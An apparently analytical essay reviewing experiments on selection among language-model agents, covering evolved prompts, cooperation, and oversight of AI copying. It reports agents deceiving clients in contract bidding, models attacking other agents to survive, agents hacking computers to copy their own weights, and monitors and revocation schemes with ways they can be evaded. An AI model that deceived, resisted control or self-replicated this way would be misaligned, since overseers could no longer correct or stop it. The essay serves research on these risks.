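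Selection among language models could also be more dangerous than human evolution because the models already have a concept of copying. If agents that deliberately sought to be copied left more descendants, selection could favour that goal directly rather than through substitutes like hunger.

The speed of selection also matters. Modern contraception has existed for only about three human generations. If an inherited desire for children gave people who have it 20% more descendants, it would take about 12 generations, or more than 300 years, to spread from 10% of the population to half. Human drives may therefore lag behind the environment only temporarily. AI lineages with short generations could adapt sooner, but if copying were the measure of success, their new goals would serve copying and not necessarily people.

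### An experiment on selected goals

Comparing populations selected by score with populations selected by lottery can show whether selection made a trait more common. To show that selection had produced a goal, researchers would also need agents that could learn and an inherited standard that could change.

They might give language-model agents identical, fixed weights and a short set of criteria for judging their own work. Each agent would use its criteria to decide which methods to remember. Its descendants would inherit the criteria, slightly changed by another language model, but not the memories. Every generation would face different tasks, so no fixed method would work for long. In the scored populations, the number of completed tasks would determine which agents reproduced. Nobody would read the criteria or use them to choose parents.

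Suppose extra computing time helped with most of the tasks, but the researchers never mentioned it in the original criteria or rewarded agents for getting it. After many generations, the researchers would give the evolved criteria to new agents with empty memories and place them in an unfamiliar world. There, the agents could get computing time only by new methods, and they would know it would not help with their tasks. If they learned to get it anyway, and switched methods when the researchers blocked the first one, they would be pursuing it as a goal rather than repeating a habit or using it as a means to finish the tasks.

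The same language model would introduce changes in the scored and lottery populations, so any tendency it had to write computing time into the criteria would affect both. If selection had no effect and ties were impossible, the scored population would seek computing time more than its lottery partner in all ten matched pairs only about once in 1,000 experiments.

The researchers could then put the evolved criteria into some members of the original population and leave the rest unchanged. If the criteria had spread because they produced the goal, agents that received them should complete more tasks and leave more copies in the original environment. Removing only the part that makes agents seek computing time should reduce that advantage. If removing it made no difference, the goal probably spread only because it was correlated with another trait that was selected.

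## What happens when language-model agents are put under selection

Researchers can put language-model agents under selection by keeping the model's weights fixed and letting only the agents' instructions vary. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, with agents that answer arithmetic questions. These agents had too little freedom to reveal much about goals. But the study is unusually good evidence that such agents can evolve a trait that no rule rewarded, because it included a condition without selection.

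### An arithmetic market

Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer. The agents differed only in their system prompts. The researchers wrote a plain two-sentence prompt and had the same model rewrite it for each of the 20 founders. They asked only for variation and let the model add or remove sentences and constraints.

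Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they produced. A token is a word or part of a word, and companies usually charge for language models by the token. An agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. Its replacement received a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random.

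At first, average losses were about the same in both markets. The average agent in the accuracy market got 37% of its answers right and lost 215 units a round, while the average agent in the token market used 309 tokens and lost 209 units. At either rate, an agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

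The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Fines for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection in the token market favored using fewer tokens, and accuracy collapsed as a correlated response because agents need tokens to get the answer right. The researchers had switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.78 among agents that had never been under selection, so selection did not create the link.

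The changes are visible in the agents' prompts. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Those in the accuracy market instructed agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations.

### What changed without selection

The third condition had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the researchers' program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. Any trend in this condition must come from chance or from the way the model rewrites prompts.

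Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was significant at the usual 5% level by itself (p = 0.039), but not after correction for the study's 12 statistical tests (p = 0.117). The rewriting model may therefore tend to make prompts more elaborate, which would improve accuracy with or without selection. In the Price equation, that tendency would belong to the transmission term.

Comparing the markets with the neutral condition, which had no selection, changes the estimated effect of selection. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so the before-and-after comparison probably understates the effect of selection there. These comparisons are rough, partly because the neutral runs created about 48 new agents each, compared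 with about 19 in the accuracy market, which gave any bias in rewriting more opportunity to accumulate. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that selection explains three of the four changes in the two markets. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which was not significantly different from the rise without selection.

The agents' ancestry is also evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the ten neutral runs. One such result in a population of 20 would be weak evidence that the founder had an advantage, but the difference between the two sets of runs is hard to attribute to chance.

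Selection had this effect after few rewrites. In the neutral condition, where a tenth of the agents were new each round, a typical final prompt had been rewritten only two or three times since its founder. Each run of the accuracy market started with 20 agents and added fewer than 20 more. Much of the change must therefore have come from selection among the founders' prompts, which already varied a great deal, rather than from many small improvements accumulating over time.

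### Why the wrong answers are not a goal

The agents could not have planned any of this. The researchers never told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. They didn't tell the rewriting model about the market either. An agent that gave short answers couldn't know that they were profitable, so the change came from which prompts the program copied.

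Nobody designed the loss of accuracy, in the sense that no rule rewarded wrong answers and nobody chose agents for giving them. But Pilgrim and colleagues expected it, having picked arithmetic because they knew that written working improves accuracy. A company that cut costs by keeping its cheapest agents might not know which other traits it was changing.

But giving wrong answers is not a goal, because nothing suggests that the agents would find other ways to get an answer wrong. Researchers could check by giving them a calculator that uses almost no tokens. An agent with a goal of being wrong would avoid it or enter the wrong numbers. The silent agents would presumably use it and get the right answer, because their prompts discourage written working, not correct answers. Some evolved prompts contain instructions that a model could follow flexibly, such as putting accuracy before speed.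 These are closer to goals, but they are also what the market rewarded.

This was a breeder scenario, although the researchers had automated the breeder and made it check only one thing. As with Muir's hens, changing the measure of success could correct the problem. Suppose the market charged for tokens and also fined each wrong answer. Based on the final averages, agents from the token market would pay for 160 tokens per answer and be wrong 90% of the time, while agents from the accuracy market would pay for 443 tokens and be wrong 6% of the time. The accurate agents would do better if the fine was more than the price of about 337 tokens. If the fine was the price of 500 tokens, the buyer would have to check more than two-thirds of the answers for the accurate agents to do better. Pilgrim and colleagues make the similar, more general point that useless agents are less likely to succeed where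 people verify the work, but people don't always do so.

### Cooperation passed on as advice

Selection can work differently when agents know about it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) told their agents to finish with as many resources as possible, and said that the best-performing half would survive to the next generation. Twelve agents played a game, each starting with 10 units. In every round, half of them could donate any part of what they had, and the recipient got twice that amount. All the agents could gain if everyone donated, but each agent kept more of its own resources by giving nothing.

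No two agents met more than once, so generosity could benefit a donor only through its reputation. Before deciding, a donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds of play, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment for ten generations, five times for each of three models that are now old.

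Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents donated more over the generations and so became richer on average. GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash populations sometimes improved and then collapsed. Even among Claude agents, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish this.

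The strategies also became more complicated. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by donating 40% and then roughly match what others had given. A tenth-generation agent started by donating 62%, gave different weights to the last three donations it could see, and had a special rule for recipients who had given less than 24%.

Generosity might have risen because survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, or because new agents wrote more generous strategies than the ones they read. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, when chance alone would give about five. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out a bias in how each model rewrites strategies. A control that chose the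 surviving half at random would have helped to separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, donors could also spend resources to punish the recipient, who lost twice the amount spent. Claude agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters, but their populations grew somewhat richer on average when the option existed. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Both models were under the same selection rules, so the outcome depended heavily on the strategies each tended to write.

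### Choosing among ready-made strategies

Some studies have language models write strategies in advance, then use a simulation to see which ones spread. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did this with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into computer programs.

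The programs' scores then determined fitness in populations of 12 agents, which started with four agents of each attitude and evolved by the Moran process until only one attitude was left. Without selection, each attitude would take over in a third of runs. Under the plainest of three prompting styles, aggression took over in 14% of 500 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in about 2% for the other three models.

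With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plain prompt, aggression did so badly because aggressive agents scored lower than cooperative ones against either type of opponent. Two aggressive agents averaged 1.0 point per round, and two cooperative agents averaged 2.98. When the two types met, both averaged about 1.89, because the cooperative programs retaliated. Even when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in only 12% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance.

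This advantage was fragile. When Claude criticised and rewrote its strategies before they competed, the aggressive ones became nearly as profitable as the cooperative ones, and took over in 23% of the balanced runs instead of 2%. Random mistakes also helped aggression. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, populations with eight aggressive agents became entirely aggressive in 52% to 77% of runs, though in nine of the 12 combinations of model and prompt this was no more than the 67% expected by chance.

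In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in larger groups. They simulated 512 people, each using one of three models with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. In every generation, each person compared payoffs with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. The pressure to copy success was moderate. A person had a 50% chance of copying a peer with the same payoff, and the largest possible payoff advantage for the peer raised this to only 73%. Small random changes kept every combination of model and attitude available.

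The experiments used three games in which individual and common interests conflict. After 2,000 generations, the results depended strongly on how many agents played together. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| | Collective attitude, groups of 4 | Collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
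| **Paying for a public good** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Preventing a shared disaster** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Sharing a renewable resource** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Group size matters in the public-goods game. Each contribution is doubled and split equally among the whole group. An agent that contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four, losing half a unit, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, losing nearly the whole unit. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the population has a collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective agents, which can then prosper together, but a random group of 64 almost never will.

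Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why cooperation does well in one study and badly in the other. One likely reason is that an agent with a single repeated partner can retaliate against that partner for defecting. Willis and colleagues' agents saw only how many members of their group had cooperated in the previous round, so they could punish a defector only by hurting the rest of the group too.

In the second study, people made every decision about what to copy, and none of them chose the collapse in welfare. Boudry would be right to call this selection by people, but it was still harmful because each person judged an agent by what it earned for them. Selection made the agents' selfish attitude more common, but it did not give them a new goal, since the researchers had written that attitude into their prompts.

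Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied agents that could read each other's programs before playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. In direct contests, the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, although they were the only ones to use feints. The researchers then used a method similar to replicator dynamics to analyse which of the three types would do well in an evolving population. Here too, people had supplied the objectives, so the analysis can show which objective would spread but not whether selection would create a new one.

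### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy that emerges when agents evolve. In the experiment, however, each agent changed individually. Agents based on six models competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' claims. After a session, the agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

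When the researchers neither allowed nor forbade deception, agents already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before they had revised anything, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood rose more clearly, by 12 to 20 percentage points. The agents had evidently also learned to bid better, since the share of contracts they won rose from between 2% and 10% to between 20% and 48%.

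The experiment didn't let some agents leave more copies than others, so it can't show that deception is evolutionarily stable. To test that, the researchers would have to put a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and see whether the honest ones spread. Some of their results suggest that truthful bidding might do well. When they told agents to reflect on how to be more honest, those using Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But those agents were still hardly honest, since the model that audited the bids counted more than five distinct false claims per session.

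Self-revision could still contribute to evolution through Lamarckian inheritance if a company copied the agents that won the most contracts and kept their revised instructions in the copies. Selection would then spread methods the agents had worked out themselves, including deceptive ones.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed models' weights instead of their prompts. They had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, another language model played an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages. They then trained each model to produce more messages like the winners.

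Training usually made the messages more popular and more harmful. Harm increased in nine of the study's ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model started with more disinformation, 7.78%, and the same training reduced it to 5.53%. The changes in sales pitches were smaller. In one case, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people preferred that trained model's pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion was not limited to simulated customers.

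Messages competed with each other, as responses did in Soubki and colleagues' study of hitchhiking, but neither model left more descendants than the other. The experiment therefore supports the view that training can produce unwanted traits without selection among AI systems. It also shows how such traits could start to spread in a population, since a company might pass them on by building its next model from the one its customers liked best.

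### Survival behaviour that was there from the start

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, seem at first to have found the drive that evolutionary arguments predict. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather resources on a grid. Each language-model agent used energy whether it moved or stayed still, and died when it ran out. It could collect energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

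In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared their energy in 83% of trials and never attacked, while GPT-4.1 agents did neither. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o agents always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when they had to cross a poisonous area. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents complied every time, even when the path was poisonous.

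Selection can't explain these results. The two-agent contests had no earlier generations in which a tendency to attack could have spread. In the longer simulations agents did reproduce, but all of them had the same model and system prompt, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited differences. An agent that happened to be aggressive might have left more offspring, but they would have been no more aggressive than other agents' offspring, so the transmission term in the Price equation would cancel the selection term.

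Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Bengio and colleagues give the same explanation for how a model might acquire self-preservation. Some of the behaviour may also have been instrumental, since an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has a reason to turn back even if it values only the treasure.

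Calling GPT-4o's aggression a survival drive seems premature. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", its attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They suggest that the original aggression may have reflected a survival instinct rather than game-playing. But a drive should appear across many situations, and a tendency that one sentence can largely remove looks more like a response to how the situation was described. The sample was also probably small, since the reported percentages and variation fit six trials per condition. That would mean attacks fell from five to one. If the sentence had no effect, a fall at least that large would occur about 4% of the time.

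The study is still relevant to selection because it suggests that populations of language-model agents would not have to evolve survival behaviour from nothing, as Ray's or Lenski's programs would. Some models already produce this behaviour when the situation suggests it. A prompt that made the behaviour more reliable could then spread if agents with it left more copies.

### Comparing the studies

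The studies that use the word "evolution" differ in whether anything was inherited and whether success affected copying.

| | What copies inherited | What was selected | Control without selection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilgrim and colleagues** | A rewritten system prompt | Solvent, profitable agents | Yes, random replacement | Accuracy rose to 94% or fell to 10% |
| **Vallinder and Hughes** | Advice from surviving agents | The richest half | No | Donations grew reliably with only one of three models |
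| **Zúñiga Bolívar** | One of three attitudes | High scores in repeated games | No separate runs, but starting shares give a chance baseline | Aggression usually lost ground, less so with random mistakes |
| **Willis and colleagues** | A choice of model and attitude | Settings that earned more than a peer's | No | Selfish attitudes dominated in large groups |
| **Ying and colleagues** | Nothing, since each agent revised itself | No agents | No | Agents won more contracts and lied somewhat more |
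| **El and Zou** | Nothing passed between competing models | Messages, not models | Only a comparison with the untrained models | Most types of harmful content increased |
| **Masumori and Ikegami** | The same prompt for every agent | No inherited differences to select | No | Survival behaviour was present from the start |

Only the first four studies put inherited differences under selection, and only Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations without selection for comparison. Their result is the best evidence in the table that selection produced a trait nobody designed, but none of the seven studies shows it producing a goal nobody designed.

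### What a stronger experiment would need

To test agents for goals, researchers would need to give them long tasks, several tools and a memory that lasts each agent's lifetime, because an arithmetic question allows too little freedom. The inherited part could still be a prompt. Researchers can read prompts, so they could find the first one that mentioned, say, staying in operation, and trace its descendants.

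The control should also match the selected population more closely. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two neutral agents every round, which suited the token market but was more than twice the turnover in the accuracy market. Each selected population could instead be paired with its own neutral population. Whenever an agent went bankrupt in the selected population, the program would replace a random agent in the neutral one, so that both went through the same number of rewrites.

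Varying what the agents know would also help. Pilgrim and colleagues hid the rules, and Vallinder and Hughes explained them, but the two studies also differ in almost every other way. Researchers could run four sets of populations, with and without selection, and with and without an explanation of how agents survive. If a drive appeared only when agents knew the rules, it would probably come from reasoning about survival. If it grew only under selection, whether or not agents knew the rules, such reasoning could not explain it. They would need to repeat the experiment with several models, both as agents and as rewriters of prompts, because the differences between models in these studies were often larger than the effects of selection.

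Experiments would need much larger populations to catch rare traits. Suppose one rewrite in 1,000 adds an instruction that makes an agent try to stay in operation. A token-market run involved about 68 rewrites, including the founders' prompts, so it would have about a 7% chance of producing at least one such agent. All ten runs together would have about a 50% chance, and most of the agents that did appear might be lost by chance. A population of 1,000 with 100 replacements per round would produce about 11 such agents in 100 rounds. Cost would not necessarily rule this out, at least for simple tasks. One run of the donation game, with 12 agents and ten generations, cost about $10 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

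Researchers could start with Masumori and Ikegami's world, modified so that agents can pass rewritten instructions to their offspring, and repeat the two-agent test after many generations, with and without the sentence about a game. If selection had turned a response to the description into a drive, the sentence should have much less effect on the evolved agents than on their ancestors, and less than on agents from the neutral populations.

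## Whether people still decide which AI systems are copied

In the experiments on language-model agents, a program that the researchers had written did the copying, and they could stop it whenever they liked. Outside the laboratory, companies and hobbyists copy AI systems for their own reasons, and some agents can copy themselves. Rana and Singh propose that safety assessors look for five properties in the whole system around a model:

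- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies last from one instance to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Some variants do better than others, whether on benchmarks, in the market or at evading detection.
- It can act on the outside world through a browser, a cloud account, a robot or an institution's procedures.

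Rana and Singh ask whether these properties together form a "functional evolutionary loop". The table applies their checklist to three kinds of AI population.

| | Commercial model lines | Open-weight models | Persistent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous copying** | Agents can start helpers, but people approve new models | Usually none, since people download and modify them | Possible if the agent controls its own files |
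| **Lasting heredity** | Weights, data, code and training methods | Weights, adapters and merges | Prompts, notes, skills and tools |
| **Variation** | Mostly deliberate | Frequent and often in the same direction | Partly written by the agents themselves |
| **Selection pressure** | Internal tests, sales and regulation | Popularity with other developers | Usefulness to owners, and perhaps persistence |
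| **Outside access** | Wide when the model runs as an agent | Depends on the user | Usually wide |

All three have heredity, variation and some selection, but so do pedigree dogs, whose breeding people control. The checklist can therefore show that a population could evolve, but not who controls its evolution. Control depends mainly on who permits each copy and who decides what counts as success.

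### Building a model and choosing one

AI now does much of the work of building commercial models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

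These are Anthropic's own figures, and Claude produced the ratings. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

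Outsiders have had trouble checking claims of this kind. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey with coarse questions. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The 26% is best treated as a rough estimate.

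Even an exact figure would not show who selects the models. When Claude writes code or runs an experiment, it mostly helps to produce variants. Whoever decides which variants to train further, release or abandon is selecting them. People still make some of those decisions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

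People can also give up part of the choice without noticing. Suppose an AI system screens 100 candidate models and passes five to a manager, who picks one. Cutting 100 candidates to five takes about 4.3 halvings, and cutting five to one takes about 2.3. By this measure, the AI system does 65% of the selecting, although a person makes the final decision. If people wrote the screening test, this is still breeding, as it was when a program removed bankrupt agents from the arithmetic market. If the AI system also wrote the test, people have begun to lose control of the criteria.

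Anthropic's index can't distinguish these cases, because it averages over hundreds of kinds of task. Only a few of these tasks, such as writing evaluations, ranking candidates and approving releases, determine which models have successors. Claude might lead all of those few or none, and the total could still be 26%. Companies that publish such an index could report automation of these tasks separately.

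They could also check whether human approval still affects which systems are copied. About 30,000 agents are at work at Anthropic at any one time, and people see very little of what they do. Mint reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company. To test its reviewers, a company could occasionally include a model with a known defect among the candidates that its AI system recommends. If the reviewers approved every defective model, they would be authorising copies without really choosing between them. That would fit neither the breeder nor the ecosystem scenario well, since people would control copying but no longer decide which traits led to a model being copied.

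### Inheritance among open models

Nobody can approve or veto every descendant of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, shows how these families of models grow. Some families on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned and the rest were quantised (compressed by storing each weight less precisely). Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. A common kind of copy can therefore leave no descendants, so an investigator should count later generations as well as immediate copies.

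The researchers measured inheritance by comparing each model's labels, such as its licence, language and task. Related models resembled each other less with each generation that separated them. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random copying errors would make children resemble their parent more than they resemble each other. If each child changes 10% of its traits at random, it matches its parent on 90% of them and its sibling on a little over 80%. Siblings can be closer to each other only if many of them change in the same way. Suppose each child has a 70% chance of dropping support for French. A child will match its parent on this trait 30% of the time, but two siblings will match 58% of the time, mostly because both have dropped it.

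The changes mostly ran in one direction. Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and 84% of the changes among the 20 most common licences followed a single ordering. The listed task changed in 23% of pairs, and about 95% of those changes followed one ordering. The researchers suggest that the changes reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits.

These changes between parent and child belong in the transmission term of the Price equation, even when strong market pressure drives them. Researchers could use the same records to measure selection, for example by comparing the number of descendants of models that had different licences but were released in the same month by similar developers.

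The study also provides little evidence about goals, because it examined labels and written descriptions rather than weights or behaviour. Two models with identical labels could differ in their willingness to deceive, and these data would not show the difference. Siblings may also resemble each other partly because of how models are labelled. A fine-tuned model's labels include the name of its parent, so siblings share a label that the parent lacks, and common software may add other shared labels.

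### Agents made of text files

Persistent agents come closer to meeting the whole checklist. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a small set of text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. It would be quite difficult for a leading model to copy its weights out of a company and run them elsewhere. Such an agent needs to copy only its text files, although the copy must then find a computer to run on and a language model to use. According to the post, these agents are unlikely to threaten human existence, but they are likely to cause harm much as computer viruses do and to be similarly hard to shut down.

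Agents could also produce their own variation. In the discussion of *Personality self-replicators* on LessWrong, one commenter expects agents to work out what changes would help them operate better and then deploy copies with those changes. Another expects that people will be happy to have most self-replicating agents around and to trade with them. Both predictions could be right, since an agent might improve its copies by making them more useful to customers. Neither commenter has data from an actual population.

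The same instructions can lead different language models to behave differently, which complicates heredity. If an agent's notes exploit a peculiarity of one model and its owner switches it to another, the agent may behave differently even though its notes are unchanged. A plain instruction such as "keep a backup of these files" would probably work with many models, so frequent switching would favour simple, robust instructions over ones that depend on a particular model.

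Whether people are breeding these agents depends on how their files spread. An owner who copies a helpful agent for a colleague is breeding it, perhaps without knowing which of its instructions made it helpful. An agent that uses its owner's cloud account to start a modified copy has taken over part of the breeding, but it has not escaped the owner's control if the owner can see and delete the copy.

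### Self-copying and evolution

In tests, some AI systems have copied themselves under favourable conditions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes experiments by Palisade Research in which agents broke into vulnerable computers, copied their own weights and started replicas that could continue the attack. Experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control on its own.

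Anthropic has tested whether AI models could copy themselves without a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the individual steps on cheap internet-connected devices, but make mistakes when combining them. More capable models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

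The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the tests left out some security measures and did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees some "vendor exaggeration". The evidence supports the claim that an AI system can copy itself under easy conditions. It doesn't show that such a system could survive for long against people trying to remove it, or that any system would start copying itself without being told to.

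A population of AI systems could copy itself successfully without evolving. Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on household devices might double its numbers within days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about 1,000 in a month. But if every copy had the same weights and started with an empty memory, the population would grow without adapting. If defenders deleted 900 of the copies, the rest would have survived because of where they happened to be running, and their own copies would be no better at avoiding deletion.

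The population would meet Lewontin's conditions if copies kept different notes about the devices they encountered, passed those notes on, and spread faster or slower because of them. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malicious software, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. Inherited notes would let later copies start with what earlier copies had worked out.

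Selection would not necessarily make the copies more intelligent. A theoretical biologist who writes as alexwasburne argues that self-copying code is not new, and that AI models are a concern because they can do a wider range of things. He also cites the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species compete for the same limiting resource, the species that can reproduce at the lowest level of that resource wins. Applying this rule to commercial AI, he expects small, specialised models to do well because they cost less to run.

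The same rule could apply to replicators competing for hijacked devices. If a large replicator needs eight free devices to make a copy and a small one needs two, the small ones could fill the network until fewer than eight free devices remained. The large ones would then stop reproducing, however capable they were. In Tierra, the parasites had a similar advantage because they were shorter than the programs they exploited. Defenders could reverse this advantage by removing simple replicators so quickly that only more capable ones survived.

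### Records and revocation

Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records that include the models that provide rewards during training. If one agent turned out to be dangerous, investigators could use the records to find the others that had inherited the same component.

Rana and Singh would also set several conditions for release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would run in isolated environments called sandboxes, and an independent system would log their riskier actions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also run shutdown tests, specified in advance, to check that agents still accepted correction in unfamiliar situations. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are prohibitions or duties without numerical limits. Their letter contains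 no data on how well the conditions work.

Records are likely to be least complete where they matter most. On Hugging Face, a parent model's description is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have descriptions with phrases such as "automatically generated". A third of all models on the site have no description. Small gaps also accumulate over generations. If developers record a model's parent 90% of the time, the chance of an unbroken record is 35% after 10 generations and about 1.5% after 40.

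Researchers may be able to fill some gaps in the records of models' ancestry by testing the models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a model descends from its claimed ancestor by comparing the two models' knowledge. For language models, the researchers took 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collected five responses to each prompt. Such a test could expose a false record even if the developer didn't cooperate.

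The evidence that the test can recognise distant ancestors is weaker. The researchers used the similarity between siblings to estimate the similarity between grandparents and grandchildren, because two rounds of fine-tuning separate the models in either case. This substitution is questionable because siblings in the Hugging Face results tended to change in the same direction. If their knowledge also changed in similar ways, siblings would be more alike than a grandparent and grandchild, and the test would seem better at recognising distant ancestors than it is. Comparing models also could not identify the source of an agent's prompt or memory.

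Whether revocation works depends on the computer that runs the agent. A company can program its own servers to check each signature and refuse to run a revoked variant. Someone who has downloaded open weights can leave out the check, and a hijacked device would not perform it. Revocation therefore works best where people already control copying. A supplier of language models could also refuse requests from an agent made of text files, but only if it could recognise them. An agent that carried its own weights would not need a supplier. Like any imperfect control, partial enforcement would favour the variants that escape it, in this case those that had lost the signature check.

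A developer that can revoke a component may also hesitate to do so. If a faulty component has spread to 10,000 customers' agents, revoking it could interrupt all of their work at once. Good lineage records would limit the disruption by letting the developer revoke only the affected branch.

### The sign of an ecosystem

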